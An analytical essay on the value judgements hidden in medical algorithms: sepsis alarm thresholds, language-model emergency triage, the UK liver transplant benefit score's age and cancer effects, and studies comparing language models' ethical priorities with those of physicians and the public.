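The exchange rate depends on the patients who only just trigger an alert, since a slightly higher threshold would leave them out. The share of all flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis is also the wrong measure, because it includes very sick patients who would trigger an alert under almost any threshold. At a score of 9 or more, that share was 11.4%, which would wrongly imply an exchange rate of about eight to one.

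The published figures do not give the risk at a score of exactly 9, but we can estimate it from them. Dutta and colleagues also report that at a higher threshold, where the model caught 60% of cases, 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. Subtracting these flagged patients from those flagged at the lower threshold leaves the patients who scored between the two thresholds.

| Patients flagged | Number | With sepsis | Risk |
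|---|---|---|---|
| At a score of 9 or more | 42,200 | 4,800 | 11.4% |
| At the higher threshold | 17,500 | 3,500 | 20% |
| Only at the lower threshold | 24,700 | 1,300 | 5.3% |

A risk of 5.3% corresponds to an exchange rate of about 18 false alarms to one missed case. If risk rises with the score, patients at exactly 9 have a lower risk than this group's average. A hospital that deliberately chose 9 would therefore be treating a missed case as more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm, over twice the rate calculated from the 11.4% average.

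### Decision curve analysis

Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to compare tools under different exchange rates in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the formula for a tool's net benefit:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, *n* the number of patients and *p* the threshold probability. At a threshold probability of 10%, *p*/(1 − *p*) is one-ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one correctly flagged case. The analyst repeats the calculation for a range of values of *p* and draws a curve for each tool, with curves for flagging everybody and flagging nobody for comparison.

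The table applies this formula to the two thresholds from Massachusetts. The results are in net cases caught per 1,000 visits.

| Exchange rate | Score of 9 | Higher threshold | Flag everybody | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 to 1 (*p* = 2%) | 20.4 | 16.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 (*p* = 10%) | 3.3 | 9.8 | −78.5 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 (*p* = 25%) | −38.5 | −5.9 | −294.2 | 0 |

Lowering the alarm threshold to a score of 9 adds about 18 false alarms for each extra case caught, so the lower threshold is better only for someone who considers a missed case more than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who considers it 49 times as bad should choose 9. If a missed case is only nine times as bad, the higher threshold is better, and if it is three times as bad, the hospital would do better to use neither.

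Nobody had to state an exchange rate to arrive at a score of 9. Dutta and colleagues identified it, as one of several thresholds they examined, with a statistical rule that balances sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases flagged) against specificity (the share of other patients left alone). The usual form of the rule maximises the sum of the two. If P patients have sepsis and N do not, this means maximising TP/P − FP/N. Multiplying by P/*n* gives

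TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × P/N.

This is the net benefit formula with *p* equal to the share of all patients who have sepsis. This seemingly neutral rule sets how many false alarms count as much as one missed case, based on how common the disease is. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of all visits, so a missed case counts as much as about 33 false alarms. Among patients admitted from the emergency department it occurred in 10%, so a missed case counts as much as nine, and the recommended score rose from 9 to 18. The rule therefore gives a missed case much less weight among admitted patients, although a missed patient there is no less sick.

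Decision curve analysis makes such preferences visible, but the analyst still chooses which exchange rates to consider. In 2008, Vickers and colleagues suggested thresholds of 10% to 40% for men considering a prostate biopsy, based on what seemed likely rather than on a survey of the men.

The result also depends on what counts as a benefit. At nine to one, the first version's net benefit, calculated from the Michigan figures, is 4.2 cases per 1,000 stays. That includes patients whom doctors were already treating. If only the 183 patients without timely antibiotics count as benefiting, the net benefit falls to −12.9.

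### Who chooses the threshold, and what they have at stake

Epic recommends a starting threshold (25 for the model's second version), and each health system then chooses its own, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). A week after the Michigan study, Epic said in a post, *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), that it gives every health system a tool for checking how well the model works on its own patients. This lets people who know the hospital make the final choice, but it also lets Epic attribute poor results to poor tuning.

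Epic has a commercial interest in an alarm that hospitals will keep switched on. Hospitals have to pay for staff time, and in the United States their quality reporting is based on one of the three definitions of sepsis that Dutta and colleagues compared. A hospital that tuned its alarm to that definition would improve its reported results but might miss patients who meet only the other definitions.

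Nurses and doctors bear the workload from alarms, and its measured size depends on whether one counts patients or predictions. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. At a threshold of 25, it caught 62% of sepsis cases. It gave six false alarms for every true one when each patient was counted once, and 24 when every prediction was counted separately. The first figure is closer to a patient's chance of needless treatment, and the second is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

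Hospitals often reduce this burden by muting alerts for several hours after the first, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. But Tuttle and colleagues found that muting could be dangerous. In their simulation, an eight-hour mute reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this happens because an early false alarm silences a later alert, just as the patient is becoming septic. Muting therefore protects staff but puts some patients at risk, and an outsider who looked only at the threshold would not notice this. The Tuttle study is a preprint, and a locally trained model might do better.

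Staff can also ignore alerts, in which case a cautious threshold does little for the patient. A member of one hospital team told Aquino, in the magazine *CAP Today*, that staff responded to perhaps 50% to 60% of its sepsis alerts within 30 minutes. The team was considering a threshold of 6%. If that figure is a well-calibrated probability, it corresponds to an exchange rate of about 16 false alarms to one missed case.

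For patients, the right number of false alarms per case caught depends on what staff do after an alert. If a nurse takes a quick look, a patient might accept dozens of false alarms for each case caught, because a false alarm barely affects them. If staff start antibiotics after every alert, the same patient might want far fewer. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest bedside checks by nurses to separate true alarms from false ones. This would spare patients needless treatment, but it would give nurses more work and less time for everyone else on the ward.

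A hospital that wanted to use patients' preferences would need to tell patients how much an alert improves their chances, and the evidence on this is poor. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the Epic model improves outcomes. It reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began, but it was a before-and-after comparison that relied on billing codes. If staff had started to recognise milder cases as sepsis, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts had saved nobody.

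### Emergency triage with language models

Language models now make a similar decision when people at home describe their symptoms and ask whether to go to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in early 2026 and found that in more than half of the clear emergencies, it failed to tell the patient to go to hospital. It told some patients whose breathing was failing, or who had dangerous complications of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two.

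Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked whether such failures come from poor medical judgement or from the wrong trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms. They reused the earlier test's case descriptions, which doctors had written and researchers had then varied by details such as the patient's race and sex. The main analysis covered 576 descriptions, of which 64 were emergencies. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies and unnecessarily referred about 10% of the other patients. The newer models that the researchers highlight caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and unnecessarily referred 12% to 28% of the other patients.

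The researchers then asked each model, separately, how likely each patient was to need emergency care and whether the patient should go. They calculated the model's exchange rate between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals from the probability above which it usually answered yes to the second question. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning, making 18 configurations. The default exchange rates varied widely, but every configuration gave more weight to missed emergencies. A clinic that changed its model, or only the reasoning setting, could therefore change its triage policy without knowing it.

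These exchange rates are only as accurate as the models' probabilities, most of which were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model reports a 30% risk for patients of whom only 10% need emergency care, and refers everyone at or above that reported level. Its answers imply an exchange rate of 2.3 false alarms to one missed case, but the rate it applies to real patients is nine to one. A model's choices alone don't show how much they depend on its risk estimates and how much on the weight it gives missed cases against false alarms. Asking the model for its estimates helps only if the answers are accurate.

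In further tests, the researchers told the models how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary visit, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. Most GPT and DeepSeek configurations with reasoning followed these instructions closely. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, and some smaller models without reasoning barely changed. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies when told that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

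Yamin and colleagues attribute much of ChatGPT Health's failure to an implicit preference against referrals. The GPT-5-mini result only partly supports this. If the exchange rate had been the only problem, catching more emergencies should have led to more unnecessary referrals. The researchers acknowledge that the service did worse than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would allow, and that it may not have followed any consistent exchange rate. They could not test the service itself, because the version in the earlier study is no longer available and its instructions are not public. Since GPT-5-mini's defaults favoured safety, those instructions may have contributed to the missed emergencies.

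The 576 cases also provide narrower evidence than their number suggests, because each description appears in 16 variations. The 64 emergencies therefore seem to come from only four medical situations. A larger analysis of 1,248 descriptions also counted cases as emergencies when doctors agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether that meant going to hospital at once. In that analysis, GPT-5-mini caught 42% of emergencies and unnecessarily referred 8% of other patients.

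The study measured whether a model sent someone to the emergency department, but not how long anyone waited there. An unnecessary visit takes the patient's time and perhaps money, and it can also delay treatment for sicker people in the queue. A single penalty for an unnecessary visit combines these harms, even though they fall on different people. A patient deciding alone has reason to count only their own harm, while a hospital has to consider both.

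Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital's clinicians choose the exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms and supply some reviewed cases, which software can use to find the matching threshold for each model. This would make the preference explicit, but it would still be the clinicians'. For systems in general, the researchers recommend asking for the user's priorities or applying a clearly stated default that favours safety. Someone struggling to breathe is unlikely to answer a question about exchange rates well, so the company's default would often apply.

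## Organ transplants: scores that rank patients

A needless trip to an emergency department may delay somebody else's care, but the hospital can usually treat both people eventually. Transplant services often can't, because giving a liver to one patient means another goes without and may die waiting. Any rule for ranking these patients therefore contains a view about whose claim is stronger. In the UK's liver ranking, the most disputed part of that view came from a shortage of data. Researchers studying kidney allocation have instead asked the public which patients they would choose, and compared their answers with those of language models.

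### How the UK liver score works

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres according to where the donor was, and each centre ranked its own patients by need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. The scheme ranks most adults on the national list by a Transplant Benefit Score, which combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*).

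NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the patient's estimated five-year survival with this particular liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Published scores are in days. If S_T(*t*) is the probability of being alive *t* years after a transplant, and S_W(*t*) is the same probability without one, the average time lived within five years is the area under each curve, and the score is the difference:

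score = ∫₀⁵ S_T(*t*) d*t* − ∫₀⁵ S_W(*t*) d*t*.

The service offers the liver to the patient with the highest score, and moves down the list if the offer is declined.

A working group chose this objective function. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group began in November 2013 with instructions to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. A year later it recommended ranking patients by benefit. The Liver Advisory Group, which writes the policy, has discussed the principles with patient groups at annual meetings.

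The UK uses the score to allocate only some livers. Very urgent cases come first. A random draw then sends about one in ten of the remaining livers to a separate list for "variant syndromes", which includes people whose main problem is something like uncontrollable itching. Patients on this list make up about the same share of new adult registrations. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, rather than brain-dead donors, still go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. A patient's chances therefore depend partly on whether the formula, the lottery or doctors' discretion applies.

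### What the five-year limit leaves out

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a short public description, says the scheme should increase the "life-years gained from transplanted livers". The scheme fully counts each year of life in the first five years after the transplant and ignores later years, so young patients get no advantage from the extra years they could gain after that.

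In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live four more years on average without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 62-year-old would live one year without and 15 with. If each person's risk of dying stays constant over time, someone with an average survival of *m* years lives an average of *m* × (1 − e^(−H/*m*)) years within the next H years. The table shows how many years each patient gains from the liver under different limits H.

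| Years counted (H) | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 5.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 15 | 8.6 years | 8.5 years |
| 20 | 11.8 years | 10.0 years |
| No limit | 36 years | 14 years |

With a five-year limit, the 62-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years over a lifetime. A ten-year limit would give the same result. The 30-year-old moves ahead only when the limit reaches nearly 15 years.

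*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, quotes the designers' explanation that they stopped at five years because data were readily available for that length of follow-up but not for longer. Declining to predict what the data cannot support is good statistical practice, but using the five-year limit to allocate livers gives every later year of survival a value of zero, a strong preference that the designers do not seem to have held. They could have extrapolated to later years and reported the uncertainty, or given younger patients extra points.

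In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group also warned the designers through official channels that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. It added that younger patients "have not yet had the chance to live their lives". Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the designers left the cap in place. They note that a 2024 paper by the developers mentions the cap as a limitation but does not say that it lowers younger patients' priority.

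### Age and cancer

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) estimated the size of the age effect from the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit, combined with synthetic data. By the usual blood-test measures, the younger and older patients were equally ill. Their scores were very different:

| Median, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
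| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Both groups' predicted survival after a transplant is close to the five-year maximum of 1,826 days, so it barely affects the difference between their scores. Nearly all of that difference comes from the prediction that older patients would die sooner without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, even though its designers justified choosing it over simpler scores because it could account for survival after a transplant.

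If older patients do die much sooner at the same level of illness, a system based purely on need would favour them too. Attia, Webb and colleagues warn that the waiting-list data may be biased, which makes that prediction uncertain. They also found that the comparable American and European scores did not prioritise patients by age.

The score also disadvantaged people with liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues found that it predicted patients with cancer would live longer on the waiting list than otherwise similar patients without cancer. In the scheme's first three years, people with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The designers had fitted separate models to the two groups, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients with cancer in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The problem couldn't be seen by reading either model alone, and appeared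 only when researchers switched the diagnosis of a simulated patient.

According to a reader's comment under the article by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues answered this criticism by saying that younger patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may be a good reason to make some of them wait, but it does not explain why a patient with cancer should be predicted to live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it.

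NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme* results paper, its statisticians had traced some unexpected results to the choice of registration year for the baseline model while preparing the update, and the Liver Advisory Group agreed to use a later period. In May 2023, after a committee discussion, the service also set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero, although that factor was statistically significant. So a committee could overrule the statistics when it thought a factor should not count, and it could have considered doing the same for age.

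### A patient who could not appeal

The age effect became widely known through a *Financial Times* investigation in November 2023, which Narayanan and colleagues summarise. The investigation followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis, who learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service how the score worked, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand.

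She eventually found a web page, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, that calculates the score. By changing the inputs, she could see how much her age mattered without knowing the statistics. Someone who can't interpret 28 variables can still check what would happen if she were 20 years older.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that it was impossible for anyone under 45 to score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures support the weaker claim that many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach a score at which an offer was likely, while some older patients could reach it before they were ill enough to qualify for the list.

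Removing the five-year limit might not have helped Meredith either. A score that counted a whole lifetime would favour young people who are otherwise healthy, and could have ranked her below them if her other conditions were likely to shorten her life.

### Deaths on the waiting list

The health service's transplant team defended the scheme by saying that it makes tough choices to save as many lives as possible, according to agediscrimination.info. According to the same page, about 700 people in the UK are waiting for a liver at any time, 69 died waiting in one year, and younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

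There is evidence for this defence. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplants did not worsen. Attia, Webb and colleagues, who criticise the score, also report that death rates became equal across the age range. If older patients had been more likely to die on the list under the old system, giving them more of the livers corrected that inequality but created another in waiting times.

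The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has varied between 6% and 12%. That period includes the pandemic, when some centres closed and the service suspended the ranking for more than three months. The scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one when it introduced the score. Narayanan and colleagues think the national list may account for some of the improvement, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from the score's.

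Even a clear fall in deaths would not settle the complaint about age, because a count of deaths gives every death the same weight. In the invented example, transplanting 100 patients like the 62-year-old would prevent about 57 deaths in the first year and add 1,400 years of life over time. Transplanting 100 like the 30-year-old would prevent about 20 deaths in the first year but add 3,600 years of life. The health service and the younger patients can agree on these numbers and still want different rankings.

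### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme and asked patients for their views. In March 2025, the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited people who had received or were waiting for a transplant to take part. In April, seven patient organisations sent a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked for more weight on years of life beyond the five-year cap, a review of how the score uses age, and independent checks of the calculation, whose weights they found unclear. They also asked whether the 2022 change had helped patients with cancer.

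Their other main request concerned quality of life, which the score ignores. One patient had waited more than three years and by the second year could do little but sleep on the sofa. "I wasn't living; I was existing," the patient wrote. Another, who received a liver at 27, had secretly planned to end their life if things got worse. Someone this unwell who is unlikely to die soon scores low, because the score counts a year in that condition as equal to a year in good health.

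By September the review had draft recommendations. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (a disease of the bile ducts), describes several of them in its *NLOS* response. The draft recommended that the new scheme rank patients by need, with measures of quality of life added, and not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended giving patients a tool for calculating their own priority and a way to appeal. The charity supported all of this, but complained that changes agreed under the existing scheme had still not been implemented after more than five years.

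These proposals would not simply undo the five-year limit, because a score based on need ignores how long anyone lives after a transplant. It would give the 30-year-old in the example no credit for the extra decades, and if it still predicted survival from age, the 62-year-old would stay ahead. Leaving age out of the prediction would help the younger patient, since two people with the same test results would then have the same priority. This is a compromise between valuing years and valuing urgency that neither patient would have chosen for themselves.

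NHS Blood and Transplant makes the final decision. The recommendations go to its medical director and senior management team, according to the British Liver Trust. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 lists changes only to how many livers a centre may accept at once and to the criteria for splitting a liver between two patients. Late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) told its advisory group that statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement whatever the review required.

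### Asking the public who should get a kidney

Narayanan and colleagues do not object to ranking patients by benefit if that goal was chosen through a democratic process. They point to *Voices in the Code*, a book about an American kidney-matching algorithm developed with public participation. Participants found flaws that the developers had missed. But the process took a decade, and a far worse system stayed in use in the meantime.

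Surveys are quicker. In a 2020 study on adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to human values, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. These three differences make eight types of patient and 28 pairs, and each participant judged all 28. Researchers can rank the types by how often participants chose each one.

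Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, used these answers and those from two other studies to test nine language models, including 2024 and 2025 versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. They gave the models the same choices and ran each model many times to see which values appear when a model makes such choices. No hospital was using the models to allocate kidneys.

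The models mostly agreed with people when the patients differed in only one respect. Like the human majority, they chose younger patients over older ones and lighter drinkers over heavier ones. The exception was the number of dependent family members. People favoured patients with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent.

The models differed more from people when they had to weigh one consideration against another. People generally gave age more importance than drinking, but many models did the opposite. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever the other facts, while people would sometimes choose the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

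An invented example shows how the two patterns can look alike. Suppose a points system gives 4 points for youth, 3 for light drinking and 2 for good health. A young heavy drinker with a history of cancer scores 4, and an older, healthy, light drinker scores 5 and gets the kidney. If youth is worth 6 points instead, the young patient gets it. Both systems put age first, drinking second and health third, and they agree whenever patients differ in only one way. If people in a public consultation were asked only which considerations matter most, their answers would therefore fit both systems equally well.

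In another set of cases, chosen because people disagree about them, most of the models often picked a different patient from the one most people chose. Compared with people, the models gave more weight to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient would be able to work, and less to time already spent waiting. A hospital that asked one of these models to rank patients would get a policy close to the stated aim of the UK scheme, without anyone having argued for it.

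### Disagreement and the option of a coin toss

Answers also varied far more between people than between repeated runs of the same model. Across the 14 choices in one experiment, about 17% of human answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6%. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing many people with one model run many times because a single deployed system would answer the same question repeatedly.

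When organs are scarce, a drawback of a tool that always follows the majority is that the minority's views have no effect on any patient's chances. Suppose that 60% of the public would choose one type of patient over another. If the same choice arises a hundred times, the favoured type receives all 100 kidneys.

When given the option to flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, people used it across most of the cases, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but still far less than people did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

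People may choose the coin because they think the two patients have equal claims, or because they do not want to be responsible for somebody's death. Either way, a coin gives both patients the same chance, whereas a score almost never produces a tie. If one patient's predicted benefit is 1,201 days and another's is 1,200, the first gets the liver, even though no survival model is accurate to within a day. A transplant service can deliberately use chance when it cannot compare patients on one scale, as with the lottery that reserves one liver in ten for variant syndromes.

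Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on another ten from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When people could also flip a coin, it rose from 45% to 66%. The trained models began to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

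Part of this failure is unavoidable. If people split 60 to 40 on a case, any single answer will be wrong for at least 40% of them. Training can bring a model closer to the average of a group, but it cannot make the group agree. The researchers used open elicitation, which means they asked people for their preferences directly. However, the participants came mainly from Western, educated and fairly wealthy populations, and the studies did not specifically recruit people waiting for a kidney, who have the most at stake.

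### When one patient's gain is another's loss

Asking the patients would fill that gap, but it would not produce a ranking, because each person waiting for a liver has an overwhelming reason to want the next one. A hospital can adjust an alarm to suit its patients on average, since most of them gain something from a better balance between missed cases and false alarms. Adjusting a ranking can only change who gets the liver when two adults each need a whole one and only one is available.

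Consulting organisations instead of individuals shifts the conflict from patients to the groups that represent them. Four of the seven groups behind the joint statement represent people with particular diseases, and none is specifically for people with liver cancer or alcohol-related disease. All four patients whose stories it includes were under 50 at their transplant, while the median age of people joining the list is about 55. The complaints may be entirely justified, but the statement includes no older patient who would lose a liver under the proposed changes, and 103 self-selected signatures cannot show what such a patient would say.

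The service could also ask how badly each person needs the transplant, which is roughly what adding quality of life to the score would do. PSC Support agrees with the review that good tools for measuring this are lacking. If the answers affect priority, patients will have a reason to exaggerate their symptoms, and those who answer honestly will fall behind. Objective signs, such as repeated infections, would be harder to exaggerate but would miss some of the suffering that patients describe. PSC Support wants to give higher priority to patients whose quality of life is poor while they wait. But health services that count quality-adjusted life years usually look at life after treatment instead, which, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, can lower the priority of disabled people.

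Another approach is to ask people before they know whether they will ever need a liver, or at what age. Many might then accept a rule that favours the young, because it would improve their own chances of reaching old age. That reasoning works for someone who would live under the rule from birth, but a 62-year-old on the list today would be ranked lower under the rule without having had its protection when young. The rule would also help people born with liver disease more than people who develop the disease late in life, so even healthy respondents would need to know how likely each case was.

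Patients can still agree on a good deal. Nobody on the list benefits from a score that their own doctor cannot explain, and hardly anyone would defend a model that treats cancer as a sign of longer life. A public calculator and a published list of weights would not take a liver from anyone. An appeals process could, because a successful appeal moves one patient up the list and others down. Those who move down will probably never hear of the appeal, so whoever decides it would have to represent their interests too.

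## Medical advice from language models

A patient who asks a language model whether to have a treatment usually isn't competing with other patients for it, as people on a transplant list compete for organs, so the advice could follow that patient's values alone. Whether it does depends on how the developer trained the model and who wrote its instructions, and the patient may know nothing about either.

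### One boy, three letters

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy whose height has stayed at the 10th percentile for his age. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a stimulation test. A normal result is above 10 in the United States but above 7 in many other countries, so whether he has a deficiency depends partly on where he lives. He has no known mutation that affects growth, and his bone age is 15, so his skeletal development is not delayed. Treatment would take about two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, and he might gain 2 cm or nothing. The boy may think treatment is worthwhile even if his doctor, parents or insurer does not.

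The researchers gave this case to GPT-4 in three separate sessions. In the role of the boy's physician, it wrote to the insurer and strongly recommended starting treatment as soon as possible. As the insurer, it refused to pay. As the parents, it wrote the boy an affectionate letter advising him against treatment.

The boy's age, height, hormone level and bone age were the same each time, but the interpretation differed between letters. In the physician's letter, a bone age of 15 meant that time was running out, but in the insurer's it meant that he was growing as expected. The physician's letter described his height as a significant deviation from normal growth, while the parents' letter told him that his hormone levels were normal. Someone who saw only one letter could easily mistake its interpretation for medical fact.

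This is a demonstration rather than a measurement, because the prompts determined much of what GPT-4 wrote. The physician's prompt asked for a letter seeking approval, and the parents' prompt asked for a letter discouraging the boy. Only the insurer's prompt left the answer open. The article prints one shortened output for each role and none without a role, so it does not show what GPT-4 would have advised by default, or how often. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) does not mention what the prompts requested and describes GPT-4 as simply assessing the case from different perspectives.

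The insurer's role is realistic, however. Harvard Magazine reports that health insurers have begun to automate decisions about which treatments to authorise, and that patients and doctors have sued them over it. Isaac Kohane, one of the researchers behind the demonstration, estimates that a 3% fall in authorisations across the system could redirect billions of dollars.

Values enter a language model at several stages, according to Yu and colleagues. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which the developer selects and filters. In fine-tuning, contractors write example answers and raters rank the model's outputs. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Companies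 that build products on the model add their own instructions, and users add more. The model can have a default answer about growth hormone even if none of these people thought about it.

Simpler tools contain values too, but outsiders can find them more easily. Until 2021, guidelines recommended estimating kidney function with an equation that adjusted for whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to make the estimates more accurate, but critics objected that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force recommended an equation without it. The critics could point to the term they wanted to remove. A language model has billions of parameters, and none of them is labeled as the weight it gives to a patient's wishes, so an outsider has to infer that weight from the model's answers.

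### Inferring priorities from fifty dilemmas

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used a test called ValuePrism, which is based on four principles from medical ethics. Autonomy means that patients' wishes should count. Beneficence means that treatment should do patients good, and nonmaleficence means that doctors should not cause foreseeable harm. Justice means treating people fairly, including people other than the patient. The principles often conflict, and in medical ethics they are deliberately left unranked.

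Each of the 50 cases describes a patient and offers two recommendations that a reasonable doctor could make. In one, a very premature baby has severe bleeding in the brain and may survive with serious disabilities. The parents want intensive care to continue, but several clinicians think the burden on the baby is disproportionate. The doctor must either continue ventilation or remove the breathing tube and provide comfort care. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, starting from published ones. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 they kept.

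Every option has a tag for each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives four differences, Δ. The researchers then looked for the four weights, *w*, that best explained a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J.

Here *p* is the share of answers that favour the first option, and the letters stand for the four principles. A large weight means the decision-maker tends to choose whichever option promotes that principle, even at the expense of the others. To make the weights comparable, the researchers converted them into percentages that add up to 100, using π_v = e^(w_v/T) / Σ e^(w/T) with T = 0.262.

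In an invented example, a doctor must decide whether to detain a psychiatric patient who wants to go home. Detention promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy, while letting the patient leave promotes autonomy and is otherwise neutral. The differences between detention and release are therefore −2 for autonomy, +1 for beneficence, +1 for nonmaleficence and 0 for justice. The last column of the table shows how often each decision-maker would recommend detention, according to the fitted weights.

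| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Recommends detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 69% |

The percentages are weights rather than shares of decisions, and their size depends on T, which the researchers chose by testing the method on simulated decision-makers. If T were twice as large, the physicians' weight for autonomy would be 34% and GPT-5.2's would be 14%. The principles would stay in the same order, but the contrast would look much smaller.

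### Models that repeat themselves

In January 2026 the researchers gave each case to 12 models, ten times per model. Twenty-five physicians in the United States, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, answered each case once.

When asked about the same case repeatedly, the median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Physicians disagreed with one another far more. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models' answers varied no more in the cases that divided physicians than in the others. A patient who asks the same model again will therefore probably get the same answer, though another doctor may well give a different one.

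This consistency did not depend on the exact instructions. When the researchers stopped telling ten of the models that they had to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options. Rewording the sentences that described people's values changed the answer in fewer than 9% of trials with three models, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing the meaning of those sentences, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, changed it in 23%. Chandak and colleagues take this as evidence that the models respond to values and not to wording. But the reversal left the answer unchanged in more than three-quarters of trials. Other considerations in a case may justify that, but a patient might be surprised that their wishes so seldom changed the advice.

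The four weights also leave much of the models' behaviour unexplained. In the detention example, they predict that GPT-5.2 would recommend detention 69% of the time, but on most of the real cases it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. Many of its answers must therefore depend on details that the tags do not capture. The weights describe a tendency across 50 cases, and an outsider cannot use them to predict what the model will tell a particular patient.

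### How far the models differ from doctors

Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the physician panel's range, meaning they were no further from the physicians' pooled priorities than 95% of individual physicians were. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which gave autonomy weights of 6% to 13%.

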